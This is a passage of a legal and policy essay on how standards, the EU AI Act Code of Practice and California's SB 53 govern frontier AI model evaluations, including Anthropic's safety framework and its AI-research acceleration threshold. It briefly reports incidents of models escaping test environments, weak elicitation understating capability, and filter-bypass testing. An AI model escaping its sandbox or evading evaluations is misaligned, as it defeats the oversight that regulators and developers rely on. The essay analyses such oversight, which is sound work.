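The judgment made the European Commission more careful. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had since tightened its review of standards and moved their references from the communications series of the Official Journal to the legislation series.

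### The cigarette test

Some EU laws make a technical standard compulsory. One directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them using methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the ISO method doesn't account well enough for smokers covering part of the filter. Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* describes research by a Dutch public health institute, which found that virtually all filter cigarettes on the Dutch market could exceed the limits under more intense testing.

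In 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the ISO method in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20). Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes* reports that the method bound manufacturers but did not bind the general public, because the EU had not published it in the Official Journal. A court in Rotterdam concluded that the foundation could rely on a different method.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that conclusion in April 2026 in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*. It said that because the foundation had seen the official ISO text, it could not use another method to get cigarettes withdrawn. The public must have free access to standards that EU law makes compulsory, and the EU must pay for that access.

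The dispute closely resembles one about elicitation, because the ISO machine arguably understates what a smoker inhales, as simple prompts understate what an attacker could get out of a model. If Article 55 of the AI Act had specified a cyber test with simple prompts, the developer's score of 12 out of 100 would probably have been the only one that counted. The outside team's 41 would have shown that the law specified a poor test, but not that the developer had breached it. A harmonised standard is less rigid, because the AI Office can try to rebut the presumption of conformity.

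### Free access and its limits

The 2026 ruling built on a dispute over toy and chemical standards. In 2018, two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. *Is It Really All About the Money?* recounts that the Commission refused in order to protect the copyright of CEN, the standards body. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P, March 2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

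Verfassungsblog (2024) noted that the judgment did not settle whether the EU must publish harmonised standards in full or whether they are still under copyright. CEN and CENELEC (2026) maintain that the latest cigarette judgment also does not affect copyright protection.

Standards bodies have therefore opened their documents only partly. Germany's DIN offers free access to 446 of the 3,614 harmonised standards in the European collection, according to KAN's *The end of the "paywall" for standards?*. Readers can view them on screen but need a paid licence to download or print them. The Commission thinks the right of access begins only when the Official Journal cites a standard, so that right should now cover EN 18286, the AI quality management standard.

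Being able to read a toy standard on a screen may be enough, but a standard for AI evaluations might include test questions and computer code. If the questions are public, they may end up in the next model's training data and make its scores meaningless. Drafters could publish the procedure and let evaluators supply the questions. Outsiders could then check whether the procedure was sound, but not whether the questions were too easy.

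It is also unclear how far the right of access extends to international standards. ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the IEC, sued the Commission in December 2024 over its decision to release some of their documents. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them, did not assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards as opposed to harmonised ones, and did not consider the effect on international relations.

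The case appears to be pending. The 2026 cigarette judgment weakens the second argument because it concerned ISO's own documents. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest April 2026* (2026) explains that the public interest in disclosure must prevail over the standards body's intellectual property rights. But EU law had made those documents compulsory, so ISO and IEC can still argue that voluntary standards are different. The outcome of the pending case matters for AI because European committees can adopt international standards as their own.

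### How much discretion the EU can hand over

Whether a private committee may decide what a standard requires is a separate question from whether people can read the standard for free. The main EU precedent is *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

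For AI evaluations, a committee could safely decide how to calculate a confidence interval. Deciding how much risk the public should accept is much closer to policy, and the draft standard on AI risk management leaves that decision to providers.

Harmonised standards have so far survived the *Meroni* limit, largely because they are voluntary and the Commission decides whether to cite each one. The Commission cites dated editions, such as EN 18286:2026, so a revised edition gains legal effect only if the Commission decides to cite it too. Critics reply that few companies will pay to defend their own method when they could follow a standard the Commission has approved, so the committee that writes the standard holds real power even though compliance is voluntary. The critics seem right about how companies behave, but the Commission's review is still a check that would be missing if the law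 automatically adopted the latest edition.

EU legislators do not always require this check. The tobacco directive cites the ISO standards by number but without dates, which lawyers would normally read as a reference to the current editions.

### American limits on moving references

When a US federal agency incorporates a technical standard into a regulation by reference, 1 CFR part 51 limits the incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved. "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). To adopt a new edition, the agency has to amend its regulation, which normally means publishing a proposal and considering public comments.

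That rule does not bind Congress or state legislatures, but constitutional law limits them too. Many state courts let a legislature adopt an existing edition of a private code but treat the automatic adoption of future editions as an unlawful transfer of lawmaking power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected particularly to giving companies power over their competitors. An AI standard could raise the same concern if the biggest developers wrote it and required tests that only they could afford.

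The Supreme Court was more permissive about private help in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecoms companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025) explains that a private non-profit company calculates the rate each quarter, and the FCC reviews and approves it. An appeals court had ruled that Congress's delegation to the FCC, combined with the FCC's reliance on the company, was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement.

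The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that an agency that "retains decision-making power" may ask private parties for recommendations, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025). An agency could therefore take a testing standard from a private committee, as long as the agency made the final decision.

The FCC does not have to review the rate very closely, since under its own rules the rate counts as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. Congress could try a similar arrangement for AI, letting a new edition of a standard take effect unless an agency objected within a few weeks. Courts might demand more of that agency, because choosing how to test for weapons risks takes far more judgement than calculating a contribution rate.

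### Copyright in incorporated standards

Standards bodies often pay for their work by selling their standards, and American courts have struggled with how to treat that business when a standard becomes law. Peter Veeck posted on his website the building codes of two small Texas towns, which had adopted a private organisation's model code. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the organisation could not use copyright to stop him from publishing the towns' law.

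The Congressional Research Service notes that other appeals courts have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Since 2018, courts have increasingly asked whether posting a standard is fair use, an exception that allows some copying of protected works. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a non-profit group's posting of incorporated standards was fair use.

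In April 2026, the Third Circuit extended this reasoning to UpCodes, a for-profit company that had posted the ten ASTM standards from the building code. The court thought UpCodes' purpose differed from ASTM's, because ASTM tells industry about current best practice while UpCodes tells people what the law is. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) reports that the court accepted the copying of whole documents, including non-mandatory notes and annexes. The ruling is preliminary. It denied ASTM an order requiring UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continues, but it did not remove their copyright.

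ASTM earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards, but the court had little evidence of how much comes from standards that are part of the law. The court also noted that nine of the ten documents were out of date, which probably limited the damage to sales. With a moving reference, however, the free copy would always be the edition that the standards body was trying to sell, so a law that kept up with AI testing could do more harm to the organisation that wrote the tests than a law that cited a fixed edition.

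EU law now requires free access to compulsory standards, but none of these rulings does. Under US federal law, an incorporated document must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, which can mean available for a price. The price would matter little to a large developer, but it might matter to an independent researcher who wanted to check the developer's tests.

### Requiring "the current NIST or ISO evaluation standard"

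Suppose a legislature ordered developers to follow "the current NIST or ISO evaluation standard". NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US federal agency, so if Congress wrote the law, the objection to private lawmaking would apply only to ISO. If a state wrote it, both NIST and ISO could change state law by revising their standards. A federal agency could not require "the current" standard in a regulation. In Europe, the *Meroni* limit would be a serious obstacle, and the EU would have to provide the ISO text for free.

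The phrase is also vague. NIST and ISO publish several documents on AI, and the best-known mostly cover how an organisation manages risk. The developer in the invented case could not learn from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 whether to fine-tune its model.

Some states have nevertheless referred to these documents in general AI laws. According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, Texas gives a defence to companies that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one, and the statute refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST document. This moving reference is fairly safe because companies don't have to follow the document and can choose another. Colorado's original AI Act went further and required companies that use AI systems to align their risk programmes with such a framework. A state working group later proposed removing the references.

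A New York bill, S 1169, would let the state's Attorney General designate standards that companies could follow instead of NIST's framework. This looks like the most workable model for AI evaluations, because a public official could approve each new edition of a standard without waiting for the legislature, and companies would know which edition applied. But if the regulated companies wrote the standard, the official would need staff who could recognise a weak test. Otherwise the approval would satisfy the rule against private lawmaking without improving the test.

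SB 53 avoids the delegation problem by making no standard binding. Section 22757.12 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but names no particular document or edition. No standards committee gains power over California law, and the legislature never has to update a reference. The drawback is that the law sets no minimum, so a developer could presumably comply by explaining why it follows no outside standard.

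A private standard can still become binding if a developer promises in its framework to follow it. This creates no delegation problem, because a company is free to promise to follow "the current edition". But if ISO then published a new edition, the developer's duty would change without any change to the wording of its framework. It is unclear whether that would count as a "material modification" that the developer had to publish and justify.

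Paywalls could also become a problem again, since the public would see the company's promise but might have to buy the standard to learn what it meant. UpCodes' argument for posting the text would be weaker because the standard would be part of a company's promise, not the law. A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by naming a dated edition and describing in its own words the steps it adopts.

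## Codes of practice and the duty to comply or explain

A developer that promises to follow a technical standard chooses the standard itself. The EU AI Act provided for a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and each company can choose whether to sign. Article 55 binds every provider of a systemic-risk model whether or not it signs, so a provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other means.

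### What signing does in law

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only a provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity.

Many commentators have overlooked the difference. In *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication Of The First General-purpose AI Code Of Practice*, for example, the law firm UGGC Avocats wrote that signing should bring a "presumption of compliance". The European Parliament and Council rejected this reading in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and denies that they grant a presumption of conformity. The same recital says that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites "Article 54(2)" for this, almost certainly a slip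 for 55(2), since Article 54 is about authorised representatives.)

Signing the EU AI Office's Code therefore proves nothing by itself about a test. Evidence that the provider followed the Code helps its case but is not conclusive, as the Code acknowledges.

Signing has practical advantages, though. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so a signatory knows roughly what it will have to show. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. And a provider that followed the Code closely could argue that the Commission should not punish it for relying on a document the Commission had declared adequate. EU courts sometimes protect such legitimate expectations, but they have not yet had to decide whether the Code creates one.

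If the developer in the invented case had signed the Code, its simple prompts would have fallen short of the requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. The Code is not itself law, so the AI Office could not fine the developer just for breaking it and would have to establish a breach of the Act. But the developer would have lost its easiest defence, and, having signed, would find it awkward to argue that nobody could have expected more than simple prompts.

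### How the Code was approved

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission confirmed the Code as a compliance tool. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reports that the Commission published its own assessment and one from the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the Board found that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. They assessed the text of the Code, not the adequacy of any particular company's evaluations.

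The original Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, a type of binding decision that a committee of member states votes on. The Act did not explain what "general validity" meant. It could have meant that the Code would apply to companies that had not signed it. But the GDPR uses the same phrase for codes of conduct that remain voluntary, so it may have meant only official recognition throughout the EU. The Commission appears never to have used this power.

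In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a document with such limited legal effect did not need one. The Commission also now assesses a code's adequacy alone, where previously the AI Office and the Board did so together. It must do this "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" and publish the result.

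Even after the amendment, Article 55(2) refers to companies that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the power to approve codes formally no longer exists. The sensible reading is that "approved" now means "assessed as adequate", as recital 41 suggests.

The Omnibus did not change Article 56(9), which lets the Commission adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if a code proves inadequate. Such rules would bind every provider, whether or not it had signed the code. The Commission must keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives, so it could presumably change its assessment if the testing provisions fell far behind the science. It could then set binding rules on evaluation without first asking the standards bodies, though it would have to declare its own flagship code inadequate.

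### Who has signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The list of signatories has become slightly shorter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign, and signatories may withdraw at any time. All the large AI companies that MLex named among the first signatories are still on the list. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no systemic-risk model, in which case the Safety and Security chapter places no obligations on them for now.

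Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the code. It refused in July 2025, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it still had not signed a year later. Meta has signed a different code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content, as its European policy chief explained in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). That code does not cover how Meta tests its models for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the Commission's list of signatories.

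A signatory commits only to the version it signs. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each update. A company that dislikes a stricter testing requirement could therefore decline to sign the new version, but it would then presumably have to justify its methods much as a non-signatory does.

### How the Taskforce interprets the Code

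The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. At its meetings, the Office can explain how it interprets particular provisions before a dispute arises.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed marginal-risk clauses, which typically let a developer accept a risk because other available models already pose it. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office said that companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions on evidence and procedure. The Office also said that data on how people use a model can be used to assess its risks after release. In the invented case, a developer that saw customers connecting its model to hacking tools would have a reason to doubt the model's score of 12, which the model got without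 any tools.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, goes into even more detail on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. It examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would with legislation, and turns the result into a checklist. Commitment 8 matters for testing because it requires companies to give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

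These interpretations do not bind courts, but a signatory that ignores one will find it hard to claim later that it misunderstood the Code. Companies that have not signed do not sit on the Taskforce, even though the Office may compare their measures with the Code as the Taskforce interprets it.

### The route for those who do not sign

Under Article 55(2), a provider that does not adhere to an approved code or comply with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In paragraph 95 of its guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission expects such a provider to explain how its measures meet its obligations. The Commission suggests doing this, for example, through a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that the AI Office may send these providers more requests for information and for access to evaluate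 their models, because the Office will know less about what they do.

The gap analysis makes the Code relevant even to companies that reject it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, interprets the requests as showing that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. That goes somewhat further than the Act, which requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A company could in principle show that it meets Article 55 by doing something quite unlike what the Code describes.

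The duty to "demonstrate" may also make a non-signatory easier to fine. To penalise a poor test, the AI Office has to show that the test was poor. But if a provider gives no serious account of its alternative means, the Office could argue that this breaches Article 55(2) whatever the quality of the test. The paragraph refers to providers that do not "adhere" to a code, so the same argument might work against a signatory that has departed from its commitments.

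A good explanation gives the Office something it can check. The developer in the invented case could admit that the Code calls for stronger elicitation, then report that it picked 20 of the 100 tasks at random, gave the model tools and fine-tuning, and saw it solve only 3. This is far better than writing that its method "suits the nature of the model", which the Office would learn nothing from. In this case, the check would show that the evidence is weak, because a fine-tuned model that could solve 30 of the 100 tasks, the developer's danger threshold, would still solve three or fewer in a random sample of 20 about 8 percent of the time. The Office could reasonably ask the developer to run the other 80.

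### British workplace safety codes

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives codes of practice a stronger legal effect. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, approves the codes with a minister's consent. Employers do not sign them, and failing to follow one is not an offence in itself. But under section 17, if prosecutors prove that an employer departed from a relevant provision, the court treats the matter in question as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

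One of these codes deals with legionella, bacteria that can spread through a building's water system and cause fatal pneumonia. It calls for a competent person to take charge of controlling the risk. If a hotel appointed nobody, prosecutors would only have to prove that, and the hotel would then have to show that it had controlled the risk properly anyway.

A similar rule in the AI Act would help the AI Office considerably, because the provider has most of the evidence about its own tests. In the invented case, the Office would prove that the developer had used only simple prompts, and the developer would then have to show that its test was still as good as the law required.

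The rule would work less well for AI evaluations, however, because many of the Code's provisions are open-ended. A court can easily find out whether a hotel appointed someone, but whether a technique was "state-of-the-art" is often the point in dispute, so the Office might have to prove most of its case before the burden shifted. Some of the Code's more precise provisions, such as 20 business days for testing, are only examples. A minister consents to each British code, whereas the EU has just abolished the vote by member states that could have given its Code more democratic authority. It would therefore be hard to justify using the Code to shift the burden of proof onto companies that never agreed to it.

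### Comply or explain in corporate governance

The duty on non-signatories looks more like the rule for companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. Since the early 1990s, following a report by the Cadbury Committee, these companies have had to state whether they follow a code on how to run their boards and explain any departure. The code recommends, for instance, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A company can legally combine the roles if it explains why, and shareholders decide whether the reasons are convincing.

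The explanations have often been poor. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, examined how similar codes worked across the EU. In more than 60 percent of the cases in which companies departed from a recommendation, they gave no reason or only a general one. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often justified doing so with standard phrases.

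Departing from a code can be the right decision. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing performed better than the rest, including those that complied fully. Successful companies may simply have been more willing to depart, so the finding does not prove that departing improved their results. But it suggests that a regulator should read the explanation before treating a departure as a bad sign.

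| | If a company follows the code | If it departs from the code |
|---|---|---|
| The EU Code of Practice | It can use this as evidence of compliance, but gets no presumption | It must demonstrate alternative adequate means to the Commission |
| British workplace safety codes | The regulator treats this as enough on the matters covered | In a prosecution, it must show that it complied in another way |
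| UK corporate governance code | It reports that it complies | It publishes its reasons, and shareholders judge them |

The AI Office can investigate and fine providers, so it is better placed than most shareholders to deal with empty explanations. But shareholders can read a listed company's explanations, whereas the guidelines do not require a provider to publish its gap analysis. Outside researchers may therefore never be able to point out that a provider's reasons make no sense.

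### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision on whether any provider's evaluations were adequate, or a new assessment of the Code. It was still collecting information. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission's requests for safety information went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had also sent them guidance on how to carry out external evaluations.

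After the companies replied, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. Both companies have signed the Code, so signatories can evidently still face close questioning after an incident.

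Virkkunen also told journalists that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Code contains such a commitment, with exceptions. But Article 55 of the Act does not mention outside evaluators, and Annex XI, which lists what providers must document, refers to "internal and/or external adversarial testing". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* traces the duty to Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The argument would be that a company cannot reliably assess these risks if only its own staff test the model. This reading is plausible for the most dangerous capabilities, but Meta or another non-signatory could reply that the Act leaves the choice to the provider and that the Commission is presenting part of a voluntary code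 as law.

The same document describes a workshop on 15 July 2026 where the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Office describes its views as provisional. Providers would get a much clearer idea of whom they may hire from a published score than from the Code's phrase "adequately qualified".

The Office has since turned to a more intrusive kind of testing, embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In its call of 27 November, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 to establish the state of the art in such evaluations, including what access evaluators need and what they may publish. If the Office concludes that embedded evaluation is part of the state of the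 art, signatories will have to consider it under the Code's existing wording, without signing a new version.

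## When the developer's own framework is the benchmark

The EU's AI Office can compare a company's tests with the Code, which the company did not write alone. Under California's SB 53, the main benchmark is the developer's own framework, so if two companies ran the same poor test, only the one that had promised a better test would be in breach.

### What counts as a breach

Kodama and Chen quote SB 53's penalty section, which covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and departures from the framework. A developer violates the document requirements if its framework omits one of the ten listed topics, or if its report on a new model omits the summary of its risk assessments. The state might also challenge a framework that promises only to "assess thresholds carefully", because section 22757.12 requires the developer to describe its approach to assessing them. But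 the state would be objecting to the framework's vagueness, so a clear description of a weak test would meet the requirement.

A departure from the framework is easier to prove when the developer's promise is precise. Suppose the developer in the invented case had promised to fine-tune its model before every cyber evaluation. The state would only have to show that the developer used simple prompts instead, not that the model was dangerous. If the developer had promised "appropriate" elicitation, the state would have to prove that simple prompts were inappropriate. The court would then have to apply an open-ended standard because the developer's framework included one, even though the legislature had left it out of the statute.

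The ban on misleading statements has two parts. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. Neither part mentions any particular kind of document, so a blog post or an interview could count.

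The exception protects a statement only if it was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. If a developer announced that its model "cannot help attackers" after its engineers had warned that fine-tuning would probably raise the model's score, the developer would struggle to show good faith. If nobody at the company had thought of fine-tuning, the statement could be honest but still unreasonable, given what other evaluators knew. This is the closest SB 53 comes to letting a court examine the quality of a test. The developer can avoid the problem by announcing only the true result, that the model solved 12 of 100 tasks with simple prompts.

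The fine depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. The total would depend largely on how a court counted violations, for instance whether skipping the promised fine-tuning on five models was one violation or five.

No clause lets the state call a framework too weak. Section 22757.12 uses the word "adequacy" only once, when it requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards. The section encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in what they disclose about new models.

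SB 53 does not require an audit either, so the state may have to rely on employees to learn of broken promises. Kodama and Chen explain that California law protects employees from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a statute, which includes a company's violation of its published framework. A tester who saw the company skip the promised fine-tuning could therefore report it safely, but one who only thought the framework was too weak would have no violation to report. SB 53 also protects staff who work on risk when they report a "specific and substantial" danger from catastrophic risk, but a badly designed test may not qualify.

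### The minimum that New York removed

In November 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, which pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a stronger law. The legislature had passed the act, but the governor had not yet signed it. That version required reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

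The version she signed would have let the Attorney General argue, in the invented case, that a protocol based on simple prompts was unreasonable even if the developer had followed it exactly. The March 2026 amendment replaced these duties with a framework like California's, so the Attorney General can no longer make that argument.

### Why let developers write their own benchmark?

Developers know things about their models that a legislature cannot easily find out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to tell how fast research is progressing because most of it happens inside the frontier labs. He has an interest in saying so, but METR's experience supports him. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about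 15 staff, and its view of what might slow the company's progress changed several times as it learned more.

A framework can also change faster than a statute. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them. The company could use other evidence, such as how quickly its models' overall capabilities were growing. If a 2025 statute had named the old tests, developers would still have to run them, and the results would be of little use in assessing the newest models.

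The third argument is that SB 53 turns public promises into legal duties. Before it took effect, a developer that broke its safety policy mostly risked criticism. Some promises are precise enough for a court to apply fairly easily. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic recorded that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anyone with both sets of findings could check that claim.

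But making promises enforceable may also discourage developers from making them. A company's lawyers have good reason to turn "we will fine-tune every model" into "we may consider fine-tuning where appropriate". Publishing the frameworks reduces this incentive somewhat, because customers, employees and journalists can compare them.

### Weak promises and dropped promises

ARI mainly objects that the law requires no "level of sufficiency". It argues that a company could in effect declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" because it considers them unimportant. This reading seems right. Such a framework would be embarrassing, but if it covered all ten topics honestly, the state would have trouble finding a violation. ARI adds that SB 53 does not make a company reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use, unless its framework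 requires it to.

ARI also warns that a company can drop a promise by publishing a new policy. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The wording seems to let a developer change its framework up to 30 days before telling the public. If a developer cited an unpublished change to excuse a skipped test, a court might still hold it to the old text, since the law requires it to publish the framework as well as comply with it.

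Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), one of the oldest developer frameworks, shows how such changes happen. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under its third level of safeguards without fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. But that version lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" in the original promise, and the main version history did not clearly flag the change, although a linked document discussed it. Under SB 53's rule on material changes, quietly revising a promise in a statutory framework would be riskier.

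The rule would not have prevented a bigger change in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company announced the change and gave its reasons, which is all that SB 53 would require. The new version also introduced outside review of the company's risk reports, though, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If a court read a statutory framework the same way, the developer could hardly breach it.

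### When did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's new RSP includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The blog post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development, by the time it reached this threshold. When those measures were due therefore depends on when Anthropic crossed it.

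In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

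METR had already criticised the February report for inadequately supporting its argument on the same risk. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

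Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both documents can be right, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic therefore did not concede METR's point about the July models in the filing.

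Part of the difficulty is in the word "doubling". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that by October, the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. The same figures give different answers depending on what the threshold counts:

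| What counts towards the doubling | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole speed-up | METR's estimate | 2.0, just reaches the threshold |
| Only the part caused by AI | 1 + 0.8 × 1 | 1.8, below the threshold |
| Only the part caused by AI, measured from before AI helped at all | 1.8 × 1.15 | 2.07, above the threshold |

The last row assumes, for illustration, that AI was already making research 15 percent faster during METR's baseline period. The phrase "pre-AI-assisted" supports using a baseline from before that help began. But the choice between these readings matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A court enforcing this threshold would have to interpret the wording and then decide a scientific question that the experts were unsure about.

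California would face other obstacles. The RSP is a voluntary policy, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. A breach of the RSP therefore breaches SB 53 only if Anthropic made the same promise in its SB 53 framework. The ban on misleading statements is broader because it does not depend on which document contains the promise.

Under that ban, the state could argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading, even if literally true, because Anthropic privately thought the opposite was plausible. The company could reply that its central estimate was below two and that it made the statement in good faith. The state would also have to show that the statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, which would be difficult because METR agreed that the risk was low. The state would probably lose, although the public report could easily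 have stated that the figure was close to two.

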